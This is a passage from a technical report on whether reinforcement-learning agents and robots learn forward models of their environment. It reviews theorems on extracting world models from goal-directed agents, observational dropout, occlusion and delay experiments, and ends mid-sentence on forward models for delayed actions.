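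However, memory brought a similar benefit when only the robot moved, cutting collisions from 13% to 3%. The reactive policy typically steered around an obstacle and then hit it once it had left the camera's view. Remembering where the obstacle was would prevent such collisions without any forecast of motion. Hoeller and colleagues had also trained these memories to predict upcoming images, so any forecasts in them would not have emerged without training to predict. They also trained two policies directly on avoidance, without that prediction target. Adding memory lowered the failure rate from 20% to 15% of runs with moving obstacles and from 10% to 6% with static ones, so again much of the benefit may have come from remembering the surroundings.

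A policy can even avoid moving obstacles after training only with static ones. In *N2M2*, Honerkamp, Welschehold and Valada (2023) trained three types of robot to move their bases so that their arms could follow a given path. The policy receives a map of the current obstacles around the robot, with no record of their movement. In the tests, obstacles moved at 0.10 to 0.15 metres a second, and the robots could move at up to 0.2. The table gives success rates in simulation, averaged over five trained policies for each robot.

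| Robot | Can its base move sideways? | Fetching an object, static obstacles | Fetching an object, three moving obstacles | Reaching a goal among 16 moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR2 | Yes | 97.6% | 81.6% | 84.4% |
| HSR | Yes | 92.0% | 88.0% | 82.0% |
| TIAGo | No | 91.6% | 50.4% | 54.4% |

Honerkamp and colleagues attribute the success to a learned habit of keeping some distance from obstacles. When an obstacle approaches, the robot moves away to restore that distance. A separate planner also helped by updating the arm's path at every step, and the obstacles were slow enough to outrun. The TIAGo did much worse because, unlike a robot that can move freely in any direction, it cannot easily escape something that approaches from the side. It would have to position itself early, which its training gave it no reason to learn.

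### Where reactive rules and forecasts diverge

A reactive rule and a forecast can lead to different actions when an object disappears, information arrives late, an object is about to turn, or the agent cannot reverse its decision. But an agent could have memorised the right response to each of these situations in training, so the worked test near the end of the report combines them with unfamiliar speeds and layouts.

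Occlusion removes the input that a reactive rule needs. When a car is behind a billboard, the agent can't see its bearing or speed, so it must either ignore the car or rely on stored information. If the hidden stretch is 8 tiles long, a car that enters it at 4 tiles a second will come out after two seconds, and one that enters at 2 tiles a second will come out after four. An agent that always waits two seconds will get only the first case right. One that adjusts its wait to new combinations of speed and length has at least learned how the wait depends on them. Researchers have also explored this possibility with networks trained on a ball that disappears.

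An agent might pass a test with a delayed picture without predicting. If the picture is 0.2 seconds old, a car approaching at 4 tiles a second is 0.8 tiles closer than it looks. An agent that needs two seconds to cross can allow for this by crossing only when the car's distance is more than 2.2 times its speed, rather than twice. Training with a fixed delay could produce that rule without any forecast. The test becomes harder if the delay changes from one episode to the next, or if cars change speed during the delay.

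Turns that follow a rule can mislead an agent that relies on current motion. Suppose the obstacle in the worked example always turns down a side road at x = 5. If the agent moves at 1 unit a step, the bearing stays at 45 degrees for the first five steps, which signals a collision that will never happen. An agent that knew about the turn could keep going. People can follow some turns of this kind even while the target is hidden. *Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture* describes an experiment in which a target moved in a circle and repeatedly disappeared for 0.4 to 1 second. People's eyes kept turning with the hidden target, although the size of the circle and the target's rate of rotation varied randomly between trials. Their eyes would have moved in a straight line if they had extrapolated the target's last visible velocity.

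An agent cannot correct a mistake if it cannot reverse its decision. In the two-second crossing with a car 12 tiles away at 4 tiles a second, an agent following the rule would go, because the distance is more than twice the speed. But suppose the agent cannot stop halfway and cars always accelerate by 3 tiles per second squared after passing a sign. If this car is just reaching the sign, it will cover 4 × 2 + ½ × 3 × 2² = 14 tiles and hit the agent. An agent could learn from experience to wait whenever a car is 12 tiles away. Moving the sign to 9 tiles away would reveal that habit, because the agent would still wait even though the car would cover only about 10.3 tiles in two seconds and crossing would be safe.

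## What theory says about when prediction is necessary

Theorists have found tasks that no agent can succeed at without a forward model, but these tasks are quite different from what most game-playing agents do.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known result is Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem proves only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the system's entropy, keeping it as predictable as possible, must be deterministic, always responding to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby call this fixed set of responses a model. On this reading, the theorem does not show that anything that controls a system well must contain a description of how the system behaves.

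A policy can be deterministic without depending on the state. Suppose one button in the road game turns every traffic light red. An agent that always holds it down keeps the traffic perfectly predictable, so by this standard it is a model of the traffic. But the agent acts the same for every layout of cars, so nobody could work out from its behaviour where the cars are or how they move. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, notes that constant policies like this can be good enough for immediate control but fail on tasks that require several coordinated steps. More recent theorems therefore concern agents that succeed at many multi-step tasks.

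### An agent with many goals

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of each next state, P(s′ | s, a), depends only on the current state and action and doesn't change over time. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and can reach any state from any other. A road game could meet this last condition if it puts the figure back on the kerb after a collision, but not if the collision ends the game for good.

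The simplest goal is to bring about one of a chosen set of situations now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is its depth, n. For example, reaching the far side, picking up a coin and coming back has a depth of 3. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, the robot has to choose the alternative more likely to work.

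The agent is a deterministic policy that receives a goal as well as the history. Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

chance of achieving the goal ≥ (1 − δ) × best achievable chance

The agent has to meet this condition for every goal up to depth n. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 has to achieve it at least 72% of the time. The condition covers only results, so it doesn't matter how developers built or trained the agent.

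Theorem 1 applies to any such agent when n is greater than 1. It shows that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Planning works out a policy from a model and a goal, but here a researcher works out a model from the policy and the goals.

### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

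The proof is a procedure for finding each probability from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a car sometimes brakes when the figure waits at the kerb, and a researcher wants to know how often. The researcher gives the agent a goal that requires it to get into the same situation 100 times and wait each time. The agent succeeds if it presses left as its first action and the car then brakes at most k times, or if it presses right first and the car brakes more than k times.

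The agent can't influence the brakes, so its chance of success depends on choosing the more likely alternative at the start. The researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a low k. Braking more than k times is then very likely, so a competent agent presses right.
2. Raise k by one and offer the choice again from the same starting state.
3. Stop at the first k for which the agent presses left.
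4. Subtract one half from this k and divide by 100 to get the estimate.

If the true probability is 0.3, the car will brake about 30 times in 100. The chance that it brakes at most 29 times is 0.46, and the chance that it brakes at most 30 times is 0.55. The best possible agent therefore switches at k = 30, which gives an estimate of 0.295. The researcher needs to see only the first press for each k, so nobody has to watch 100 cars. Halving the range of possible values each time would reduce the number of questions to about seven.

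A less competent agent might switch too early or too late, but only slightly. With δ = 0.2, it can choose the less likely alternative only if its chance is at least 0.8 times the other's. This is true at k = 29 and k = 30, but not at 28 or 31, so the agent has to switch at 29, 30 or 31. Even an agent with δ = 0.5 has to switch somewhere from 28 to 32. A wrong choice reduces the agent's chance of success more when k is further from 30.

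In the theorem's terms, 100 tries make a goal of depth 201. Each try adds two to the depth, one for getting into the situation and one for obtaining an outcome, and the first press adds one more.

### How much the agent has to know

The table gives the largest error that Theorem 1 allows for some combinations of probability, failure rate and depth.

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Depth 50 | Depth 1,000 |
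|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.0047 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of what is possible on goals of depth 1,000 must still reflect the probabilities quite accurately. But at depth 50, the permitted error for a rare event with a probability of 0.01 is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could meet the condition while treating the event as impossible. For example, a competent agent might never learn that one car in a hundred swerves.

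The bound is zero for outcomes that are certain or impossible. An agent with any failure rate below 1 can't choose an option with no chance of success when the other option has some chance, so its choices identify these outcomes exactly. This matters for video games because many of their rules are deterministic.

Theorem 2 concerns agents that care only about what happens immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues show that even if such an agent always chooses the best action, its policy places no limits on any transition probability. The agent only has to know which action is best for each desired outcome. Suppose a car is equally likely to brake whichever button the agent presses. Every choice is then optimal, whether the chance of braking is 1% or 99%, so no one can infer that chance from the agent's choices. The agent might still have a forward model, but it doesn't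 need one to choose optimally.

Neither theorem settles whether crossing the road requires prediction. "Eventually reach the far side" is a single goal, so Theorem 1 gives no useful bound, and it takes many steps to achieve, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply.

### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most 5 possible outcomes. They trained ten agents for each amount of training, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement.

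They used a simpler kind of choice than counts out of 100, in which the agent compares getting an outcome with missing it, each several times in a row. If the outcome has a probability of 0.3, getting it once is less likely than missing it three times in a row (0.34) but more likely than missing it four times in a row (0.24). An agent that chooses accordingly reveals that the probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32. The table shows the mean error in the recovered probabilities.

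| Steps of training | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

None of the agents met the conditions of Theorem 1. At every depth and amount of training, they failed completely at some achievable goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The extraction still worked because the agents did well on average. The mean error also shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as agents learned to handle deeper goals, similar to the scaling in the theorem for agents that meet its conditions.

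The agents in the experiment were model-based, so it doesn't show that agents learn models without being trained to. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to choose its actions, although the extraction procedure used only those choices. Much of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own estimates. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action, an agent would try each one about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03, which is close to the error in the bottom right of the table.

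So the procedure seems to have recovered the agents' models, including their mistakes. Richens and colleagues show that it should recover any agent's model, correct or not, if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to that model. They also suggest applying the procedure to existing agents that can follow goals of this form, which would be a more informative test if those agents had no explicit model.

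### Agents that choose at random or see only part of the game

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the whole state, but many game-playing agents choose at random and few see everything. Several papers from 2026 relax these assumptions.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows the agent to choose randomly, as long as its failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that knew nothing about the cars could toss a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" and always have at least half the best achievable chance of success. Below the limit, the researcher can look for the k at which the agent begins to favour pressing left. The guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents: with 100 tries, a probability of 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1, the permitted error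 is 0.074 rather than 0.048. Cifuentes also proves that, for deterministic agents, comparisons between runs of hits and misses are enough, and that the error then shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

Cifuentes's result for agents that see only part of the state is harder to interpret, because the goals still refer to the true state. For example, an agent playing the road game with a black screen can achieve the goal with 100 tries by pressing buttons at random after its first choice, since it will eventually have waited in the right situation 100 times and there is no time limit. To make the first choice well, it has to know how often cars brake, but it might never find out that it had succeeded. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if there were a penalty for taking longer. If the goals referred only to what the agent sees, an agent with a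 black screen wouldn't need to know anything about the cars.

In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav avoid this difficulty by considering observations instead of hidden states. They assume that a researcher can reset the environment and recreate a history to query the agent repeatedly. An agent that is optimal for a sufficiently rich set of goals must then encode a predictive model of what it will observe. The resets can be approximate, which adds only a small error and greatly reduces the number of samples required. Video games suit this method because a researcher can reload a saved position.

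Nayebi also asks about observations, but in the form of bets. The agent receives a history and a planned sequence of button presses, and bets on whether a particular event will follow. Suppose the latest frame shows only a billboard. In one history a fast car has just gone behind it, and in another a slow car. The agent bets on whether a car will come out within two seconds if the figure stands still. The chance is 0.9 after the fast car and 0.1 after the slow one.

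An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish these histories must bet the same way after both, so it wins half its bets on average. An agent that remembers which car it saw can win 90%. The forgetful agent falls short of the best achievable result by 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 44%. Nayebi's theorem gives the same figure as the smallest possible shortfall, c/2, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and γ is how far each chance is from one half (here 0.4). Any agent with a smaller average shortfall on such bets must distinguish the cars in its memory.

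These bets show only which outcome the agent treats as more likely. The researcher can find out how likely by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 0.05. If the agent falls short of perfect by an average of 1%, that limit rises to 0.15.

Nayebi requires good performance only on average, as in the experiment with 20 states, rather than on every goal. This condition is more realistic, but the conclusion is weaker. In Theorem 1, the permitted error shrinks toward zero as goals get deeper, for any failure rate below 1. In Nayebi's version for fully visible environments, part of the permitted error depends on the average shortfall and remains however many tries the goal involves. An agent could therefore do well on average and still be consistently wrong about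 one kind of car.

The bets are questions about the future, so it is not very surprising that an agent needs information about the future to do well at them. This doesn't settle whether an agent that has never had to answer such questions will have the same information. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test.

### What an agent needs when the game changes

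The theorems so far concern new goals in an unchanged environment. An earlier result, proved by Richens and Everitt in 2024, concerns agents that adapt to changes in the environment. Richens and colleagues summarise it as showing that an agent that can adapt to a sufficiently large set of such changes must have learned a causal model. Nayebi notes that this result assumes a deterministic policy and a limit on the agent's worst-case regret.

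A causal model can contain information that transition probabilities leave out. Suppose cars in the road game slow down in the same frame that their brake lights come on. The transition probabilities give the chance that both will happen in the next frame, but not whether the lights cause the slowing, the slowing causes the lights, or something else causes both. An agent can pursue any goal in the unchanged game without knowing this. If a developer removes the brake lights, the agent needs to know whether cars will still slow down. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

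Transition probabilities include some causal information, since they describe what follows from each action. If pressing a button amounts to intervening in the game, the recovered model gives the chance that a car will brake if the agent steps out and the chance if it waits. Nayebi proves that this is not generally enough to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose that cars brake half the time whatever the agent does, and one fails to brake as the agent steps out. Whether that car would have braked if the agent had waited depends on whether the game uses the same random draw for both actions or a separate draw for each. Both probabilities are one half either way, so the model cannot settle the question.

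### Information without simulation

Richens and colleagues state that their proof shows that a model is encoded in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Lookup tables illustrate the difference. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. A table with 100 entries for each combination, or 200,000 in total, could list the right first press for every k. Another table could list which button to press in each state to head towards any other state. An agent that only looked up its actions in these tables, without ever working out what would happen next, could perform well on the goals in the proof, and a researcher could recover the transition probabilities from its choices.

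A table couldn't cover every goal the agent might receive. By Cifuentes's count, the number of goals with two alternatives grows roughly as 2^(2nSA), where n is the depth of the goals, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. For goals of depth 10 in this small environment, that is about 2²⁰⁰⁰, or more than 10⁶⁰⁰. An agent good at all of them would have to work out its choices from something more compact than a table.

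Even then, the agent might not need to simulate anything. For the questions about braking cars, it could store the number 0.3 and press right whenever k was less than 30, without imagining a hundred cars. Storing the probability of each outcome would still count as having a forward model in the sense used here, since a forward model is knowledge rather than a process.

By Theorem 2, an agent can be perfectly capable at immediate goals without knowing any transition probabilities. The lay summary of *General agents need world models*, the conference version of the paper, therefore goes too far when it concludes that there is "no capability without understanding". Where a policy does encode a model, the theorem that establishes this doesn't show what form the model takes inside the network, but researchers can investigate that with interventions.

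The theorem also can't show that an agent lacks a model. An agent might have an accurate model but plan so badly that it fails most of its goals. Richens and colleagues note that their procedure could then miss the model, while a probe of the agent's activations might find it.

### Agents with one score to maximise

An agent trained to maximise the score in a single game doesn't meet the premises of Theorem 1. It receives no goal, so a researcher can't offer it the choice between "at most k" and "more than k". Training the same network on many games, as Lee and colleagues did with 41 Atari games, doesn't solve this problem, because the theorem requires many goals in the same environment and each game is a separate environment with only one score.

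Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much one can learn about an environment from an agent that maximises a single reward. They assume that the agent sees the whole state, has no memory and always takes the best action. They also assume that the observer starts out knowing nothing about the transition probabilities, so that every possible set of them is equally likely. Learning the agent's policy then provides exactly

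number of states × log₂(number of actions)

bits of information about the environment. The result is the same for any reward that depends on the state, unless every state has the same reward. It also doesn't matter whether the agent maximises its average reward, its discounted reward or, apart from one special case with a single step, its total over a fixed time.

The proof depends on a symmetry between policies. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ possible policies. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of all possible environments. Learning which policy is best leaves only 1 in 5²⁰ of those environments, which amounts to about 46 bits of information about the environment.

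An environment of this size has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so 46 bits is only about 0.02 bits for each. The 46 bits are just enough to specify which of the five actions to take in each of the 20 states. An optimal policy for the road game would show when it is safe to step out, but in general it would not be enough to work out how the cars move.

Harwood and colleagues show that an observer can infer little from the success of an agent trained on one score. Someone who already knew that cars usually hold their speed could infer more from the same policy, because that knowledge would rule out most environments in advance. The network that produces the policy may also contain much more information than an observer could infer from its choices, and the paper makes no claim about what form the information takes inside the agent. The result therefore leaves open whether such an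 agent learns a forward model.

Agents that follow instructions come closer to meeting the premises of Theorem 1 because they pursue many goals in the same game. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for agents with a limited range of skills. It shows that an agent that can achieve a set of aims expressed in language, such as picking up any block with nothing on top of it, must have a partial world model, which covers only some actions in some situations or only some features of the state. An agent that could reliably cross a road on request might therefore model approaching cars but not what happens at the next junction.

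SIMA 2 follows instructions, but to apply Theorem 1 to it, researchers would have to measure how often it succeeds at long sequences of sub-goals compared with the best possible player.

Some games with a single score also present many goals. In a puzzle game where every level has the same rules but a new layout, the layout shows the agent where the pieces have to go. Success on unfamiliar layouts is better evidence of a forward model than a high score on one familiar level, because the agent has to apply the same rules to different goals. It still isn't proof, since the puzzles may not include the kinds of choice that the theorem requires.

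Hiding part of the screen can also force an agent with one score to retain information, if the right action depends on what it saw earlier, as with the two cars behind the billboard. Developers can create this need by withholding frames during training, a method called observational dropout. An agent that still plays well must have retained some information about what it saw, but it may not have made a forecast.

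## Hiding or delaying what the agent sees

Reactive rules such as constant-bearing control need up-to-date input, so an agent that plays well when that input is missing or stale must carry information forward in time. Suppose the screen goes black for one second while a car is 12 tiles away and approaching at 4 tiles a second. The agent might keep pressing the same button, or wait for a fixed time. Or it might combine the car's last position and speed with the time since then to estimate that the car is now 8 tiles away. To tell this last case from the others, a researcher has to vary the distance, the speed and the length of the blackout separately.

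### Gaps in training and gaps at test

If an agent often loses sight of things during training, inferring what it can't see improves its results, so training can create that ability. Success on similar gaps in a later test shows that the agent could learn to cope with them, but not that ordinary training would have taught it to. Success is more informative if the researcher introduces the gaps only at test, because the ability must then have come from training for something else.

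If gaps are introduced only at test, an agent's failure on them is hard to interpret. The agent may have the right information about the car and still behave erratically because it has never received a black screen. Networks can be sensitive to much smaller changes. Yue and colleagues found that Pixels2Play did worse in live play than its results on recordings suggested, partly because two programs shrank the frames with slight differences that people couldn't see.

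Pixels2Play could also pass such a test without predicting anything. It receives its own recent actions as input, and it has learned to hold buttons down for several frames, as people do. In a blackout it might just continue what it was doing, which would look like prediction whenever that was the right choice. A good test therefore includes cases in which the agent has to change its action during the blackout.

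Researchers can make gaps more familiar to the agent by hiding objects in ways the game already does, such as behind a common type of billboard in a new place. They can also cover an empty stretch of road with a patch of the same size. If the agent plays much worse there too, the patch itself is disrupting its play.

### Learning to fill gaps from reward alone

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, built gaps into training to find out whether an agent would learn a forward model without a prediction target. They called the method observational dropout. At each step, the agent receives the real observation with a probability p, the peek probability. Otherwise it receives the output of a second network, M:

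oₜ₊₁ = the real observation, with probability p
oₜ₊₁ = M(oₜ, aₜ), with probability 1 − p

M takes as input the previous observation, real or generated, and the agent's last action. If several steps pass without a peek, M's own outputs become its inputs, and its errors can build up until the next real observation replaces its output. The policy's input doesn't indicate which observations are real.

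Freeman and colleagues trained the policy and M together to maximise the score in the real game. No term in the training objective compares M's output with the observation it replaces. M affects the score only through the policy's actions, so its output works as well as the real observation if it leads to the same action. The only predictions this training encourages are therefore those of things the policy responds to.

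The main experiment used a cart with a pole hanging from it. The agent has to move the cart left and right to swing the pole up and then keep it balanced. With p at 10%, the agent sees one frame in ten on average, and after about one in eight of those frames it sees nothing for at least the next 20. It still solved the task. With p at 5%, it did so about half of the time.

Freeman and colleagues also tested M more directly, because the agent's success doesn't measure how well M predicts. They trained new policies from scratch inside M, using only observations that M generated, and then tested them on the real cart and pole. When M came from a run with few peeks (about 3% to 5%), many of these policies could swing the real pole up and balance it briefly before it fell. The policies had never experienced the real physics, so M must have contained some usable information about it.

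When peeks were frequent, M didn't become a useful model. The policy could manage with the real observations it received, so better predictions would hardly have raised the score. At p = 100%, M's output never reaches the policy, so training has no effect on M. Most game-playing agents receive every frame in training, which is like setting p to 100%, although they may still learn to predict things that the game hides.

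Even the useful models had faults. In one, the pole could balance at a slant, which is impossible in the real task. Freeman and colleagues explain that balancing the pole needs only an occasional look at it, whereas swinging it up takes a longer sequence of well-judged pushes, so M learned mainly about the swing. They also trained a model of the same size explicitly to predict the next observation. To their surprise, policies trained inside it transferred to the real task less well than policies trained inside the best emergent models. The emergent models lost this advantage when the explicit model was made ten times as wide. A small network that has to predict everything may have too little capacity left for the parts that matter to the task.

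### Why a wrong model can be good enough

Freeman and colleagues also argue that a model can be almost arbitrarily wrong and still lead to a policy that works. Their example is the easier task of keeping an upright pole balanced. When the pole is nearly vertical, a table of coefficients describes its motion. A simple controller designed to stabilise an imaginary pole with made-up coefficients also keeps the real pole up, for a wide range of made-up values.

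A simplified version with one number shows why. Suppose the pole's lean x grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step unless the cart makes a correction u:

next x = 1.2x − u

Someone who wrongly believes that the factor is 1.8 would choose u = 1.8x, expecting to bring the pole upright in one step. The actual result is 1.2x − 1.8x = −0.6x. A lean of 10 degrees becomes 6 degrees the other way, then 3.6, then about 2.2, and the pole settles. Any believed factor between 0.2 and 2.2 would also settle the pole. But the wrong model forecasts very poorly, predicting that an uncorrected lean of 1 degree will reach about 19 degrees after five steps, when the true figure is about 2.5.

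The controller works because it checks the pole at every step and corrects errors before they matter. An agent that balances a pole, follows a moving target or keeps a car in its lane could likewise succeed with a very poor forward model, or none. Long gaps between observations make the test more demanding because errors accumulate while the agent can't correct them.

### How much of the game the emergent models covered

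Freeman and colleagues repeated the experiment in a grid world, where an agent collects apples and avoids fires. The agent sees only nearby squares and remembers only its last observation. If it steps right, everything in view should shift one square left, and a new column should appear whose contents nobody can predict exactly.

They compared two designs for M. A convolutional network applies the same small calculation at every square, so once it has learned to shift an apple in one place, it can do so everywhere. A fully connected network has to learn the shift separately for each square. The convolutional version had 1,201 parameters, compared with 10,650 for the fully connected one, but its agents reliably scored higher. A typical convolutional M learned to predict the result of moving down or right, but not up or left, which was enough for the task. The fully connected version's outputs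 had no recognisable relation to the next view, yet its agents scored almost as well. Their policies had apparently learned to use the information in those outputs anyway.

This matters for ordinary agents, which have no separate network whose output replaces an observation. The experiment's design encouraged forecasts that a researcher could recognise, and Freeman and colleagues also kept the policies small to make it hard for them to use information in coded form. A large policy trained with gaps in its observations might store the same information in a form much harder to find.

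The third task was a racing game with images as input. A separate network, already trained to compress and reconstruct single frames, turned each image into a short list of numbers, and M predicted how those numbers would change. The agent could still get round the track with occasional mistakes when it saw only 30% of the frames. M predicted small movements of the car relative to the road and some upcoming bends. After many steps without a real frame, it also predicted a bend that wasn't there, and the next real frame corrected the error.

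Freeman and colleagues froze M and trained a simple linear policy on its activations to measure how useful they were for driving. The policy drove best on average when M had been trained with p around 40%, close to where the original agents' scores began to fall. The best models for training cart-pole policies also came from about the point where missing frames began to hurt performance. An agent has little use for a model when fewer frames are missing, and it can't keep track of the game when many more are.

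The experiments show that reward alone can produce a partial forward model when the agent must act during frequent gaps in its observations and has a component that can hold a forecast. However, the tasks were small, and the models predicted only what each policy needed.

### Intercepting a hidden ball

Part of the picture can also be hidden, as when an object passes behind something. Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri (2022) studied this case with a version of the video game Pong in *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables*. A ball crosses the screen, sometimes bouncing off the top or bottom wall, and the player moves a paddle up or down to meet it. The ball is visible for about 1.2 seconds, then a large rectangle hides it for about 0.9 seconds until it reaches the paddle.

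A player could track the hidden ball moment by moment, or work out its final height directly from what was visible, without any information about its position in between. The second strategy is possible because the ball's initial position and velocity fully determine where it will arrive. To compare these strategies, Rajalingham and colleagues tested 12 people, two monkeys and several hundred recurrent neural networks, which pass an internal state from each step to the next.

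One study trained some networks only to put the paddle at the right height when the ball arrived. Others also had to report the ball's position, either while it was visible or throughout the trial. The networks trained only to intercept the ball learned the task without being trained to track it, and some networks in the study were as accurate as people and monkeys.

However, even the networks trained only to intercept had a future target, because their training error measured how far the paddle was from the ball's final height. They can therefore show whether a network trained to get the endpoint right also comes to represent the path, but not that an agent trained only on actions or rewards will learn to forecast.

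To find out which networks resembled people, Rajalingham and colleagues compared their patterns of mistakes. They calculated the average error on each of 200 trajectories, including whether the paddle was too high or too low, and correlated these errors with people's. A score of 1 would mean an identical pattern. The monkeys scored 0.89, and the networks generally scored lower.

The networks' overall accuracy explained only about 1% of the variation in how closely they resembled people. How accurately a linear probe could read the hidden ball's position from a network's activations explained 36%. Networks trained to have slow, smooth internal activity made more human-like mistakes than those trained only to intercept, but networks trained to track the ball matched people more closely still.

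A later study, *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* (Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri, 2025), recorded from 1,889 neurons in two monkeys. The same linear probe could read the ball's position from the neurons' activity whether the ball was visible or hidden. Its estimates correlated with the ball's true position at 0.97 horizontally and 0.83 vertically. The position remained readable after the researchers accounted for the monkeys' eye and hand movements. Networks trained to track the hidden ball had internal activity more like the neurons' than networks without that training did.

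Tracking did not make the networks better at the game. The table gives the average distance between the paddle and the ball at the end of a trial, in degrees of visual angle. One degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.

| Player | What training required besides interception | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey P | Not applicable | 0.84° |
| Monkey M | Not applicable | 1.02° |
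| Networks trained only to intercept | Nothing | 1.72° |
| Networks that track the visible ball | Report its position while visible | 1.88° |
| Networks that track the ball throughout, with separate outputs | Report its position while visible and while hidden | 2.02° |
| Networks that track the ball throughout, with one output | Report its position while visible and while hidden | 2.25° |

The networks trained only to intercept the ball had the lowest error of the four groups, even though they generally carried less readable information about the hidden ball than those trained to track it. Intercepting a hidden ball well is therefore weak evidence that a network tracks it. However, some intercept-only networks carried more of this information than others, and those networks were also more similar to the monkeys' neurons, so networks may learn some tracking without being trained to.

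From about a quarter of a second after the ball started moving, the monkeys' neural activity also indicated where it would end up, a signal that none of the networks had. The monkeys may have made an early estimate of the endpoint and then refined it by following the ball. Rajalingham and colleagues are cautious about this, because a combination of the ball's current position and velocity accounts for most of the early signal.

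The monkeys' success is also more informative than the networks' because the monkeys learned the game with the ball in full view, whereas the networks practised with a hidden ball from the start, on up to 212,480 trajectories. The monkeys did well in their first session with the rectangle in place, and were later as accurate on 150 new trajectories as on familiar ones.

A researcher could test whether a player tracks the ball or only estimates its endpoint by changing the task while the ball is hidden. If the researcher moved the paddle closer to the ball, a player that had only estimated the old endpoint would go to the wrong height, but one that tracked the ball could adjust. Moving a wall that the ball is about to hit would also distinguish the two. The worked test below uses a hidden bounce.

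### Keeping time without tracking anything

An agent needs to measure time to know when a hidden car will reappear, but this ability, which researchers call interval timing, is separate from forecasting and is studied on its own. *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025) describes a simple task in which an agent receives a video one frame at a time and has to mark a regular interval, for example by choosing a special action on every fourth frame. The researchers also trained agents on a blank video and on one that repeated a single frame. Neither video shows how much time has passed, so an agent has to keep count internally.

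*Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* (2024) uses a task based on an experiment with rats. An agent in a virtual maze waits for one of six randomly chosen durations, then must go to one side if the wait was short and to the other if it was long. The agent needs to remember how much time has passed, but doesn't need to know how anything in the maze moves.

A network can sometimes keep time without memory. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019) compares agents with and without a recurrent memory for this reason, and finds that they develop different strategies. An agent without memory could use its position as a clock, for example by walking slowly along a wall and acting when it reaches the end. In a test of prediction, such an agent might appear to remember a hidden car when it was only reading its own position from the screen. Researchers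 can check for this by preventing the agent's figure from moving while the car is hidden.

*Chronocooked* (2026) is a new benchmark for interval timing. In research on prediction, tests of interval timing are mainly useful as a control for occlusion tests, which an agent can sometimes pass with a well-timed habit rather than by predicting.

### Acting on an old picture

With a delay, the agent still sees everything, but what it sees is out of date by the time its action takes effect. *At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) gave agents a human-like reaction time by queuing each action to take effect a fixed number of steps after the agent chose it. People take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, which is 15 frames in a game that runs at 60 frames a second. An agent with no added delay can react within a single frame.

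The agents received the list of waiting actions along with the current state, so in principle they had all the information they needed, but it was difficult to use. For example, a fighter may still be standing on the ground when a jump is already in the queue, so an attack chosen now will take effect in mid-air. To choose well, the agent has to account for what the waiting actions will do. The number of possible queues also grows quickly as the delay gets longer. With 10 actions and a delay of 5 steps, there are 100,000 possible queues for every state of the game.

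Firoiu and colleagues trained agents with IMPALA, a model-free reinforcement learning method, on six Atari games with delays of up to a third of a second. In five of the games, scores fell significantly as the delay increased, while results in *Ms. Pac-Man* were mixed. In the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, agents with a delay also learned more slowly and finished with lower rewards. These agents had the delay throughout training, so unfamiliar input can't explain the drop.

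An earlier paper, *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), reports a similar limit. Its original agents reacted in 33 milliseconds, compared with more than 200 for people. Agents given the last few frames and actions as input became fairly strong at delays of 2 or 4 frames, but their performance dropped sharply at around 6 to 10. The paper suggests that a recurrent network could in principle do better, and could remember when an opponent fired a projectile and simulate its path.

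Firoiu and colleagues instead added an explicit forward model, P. Starting from the current state, they applied P once for each waiting action:

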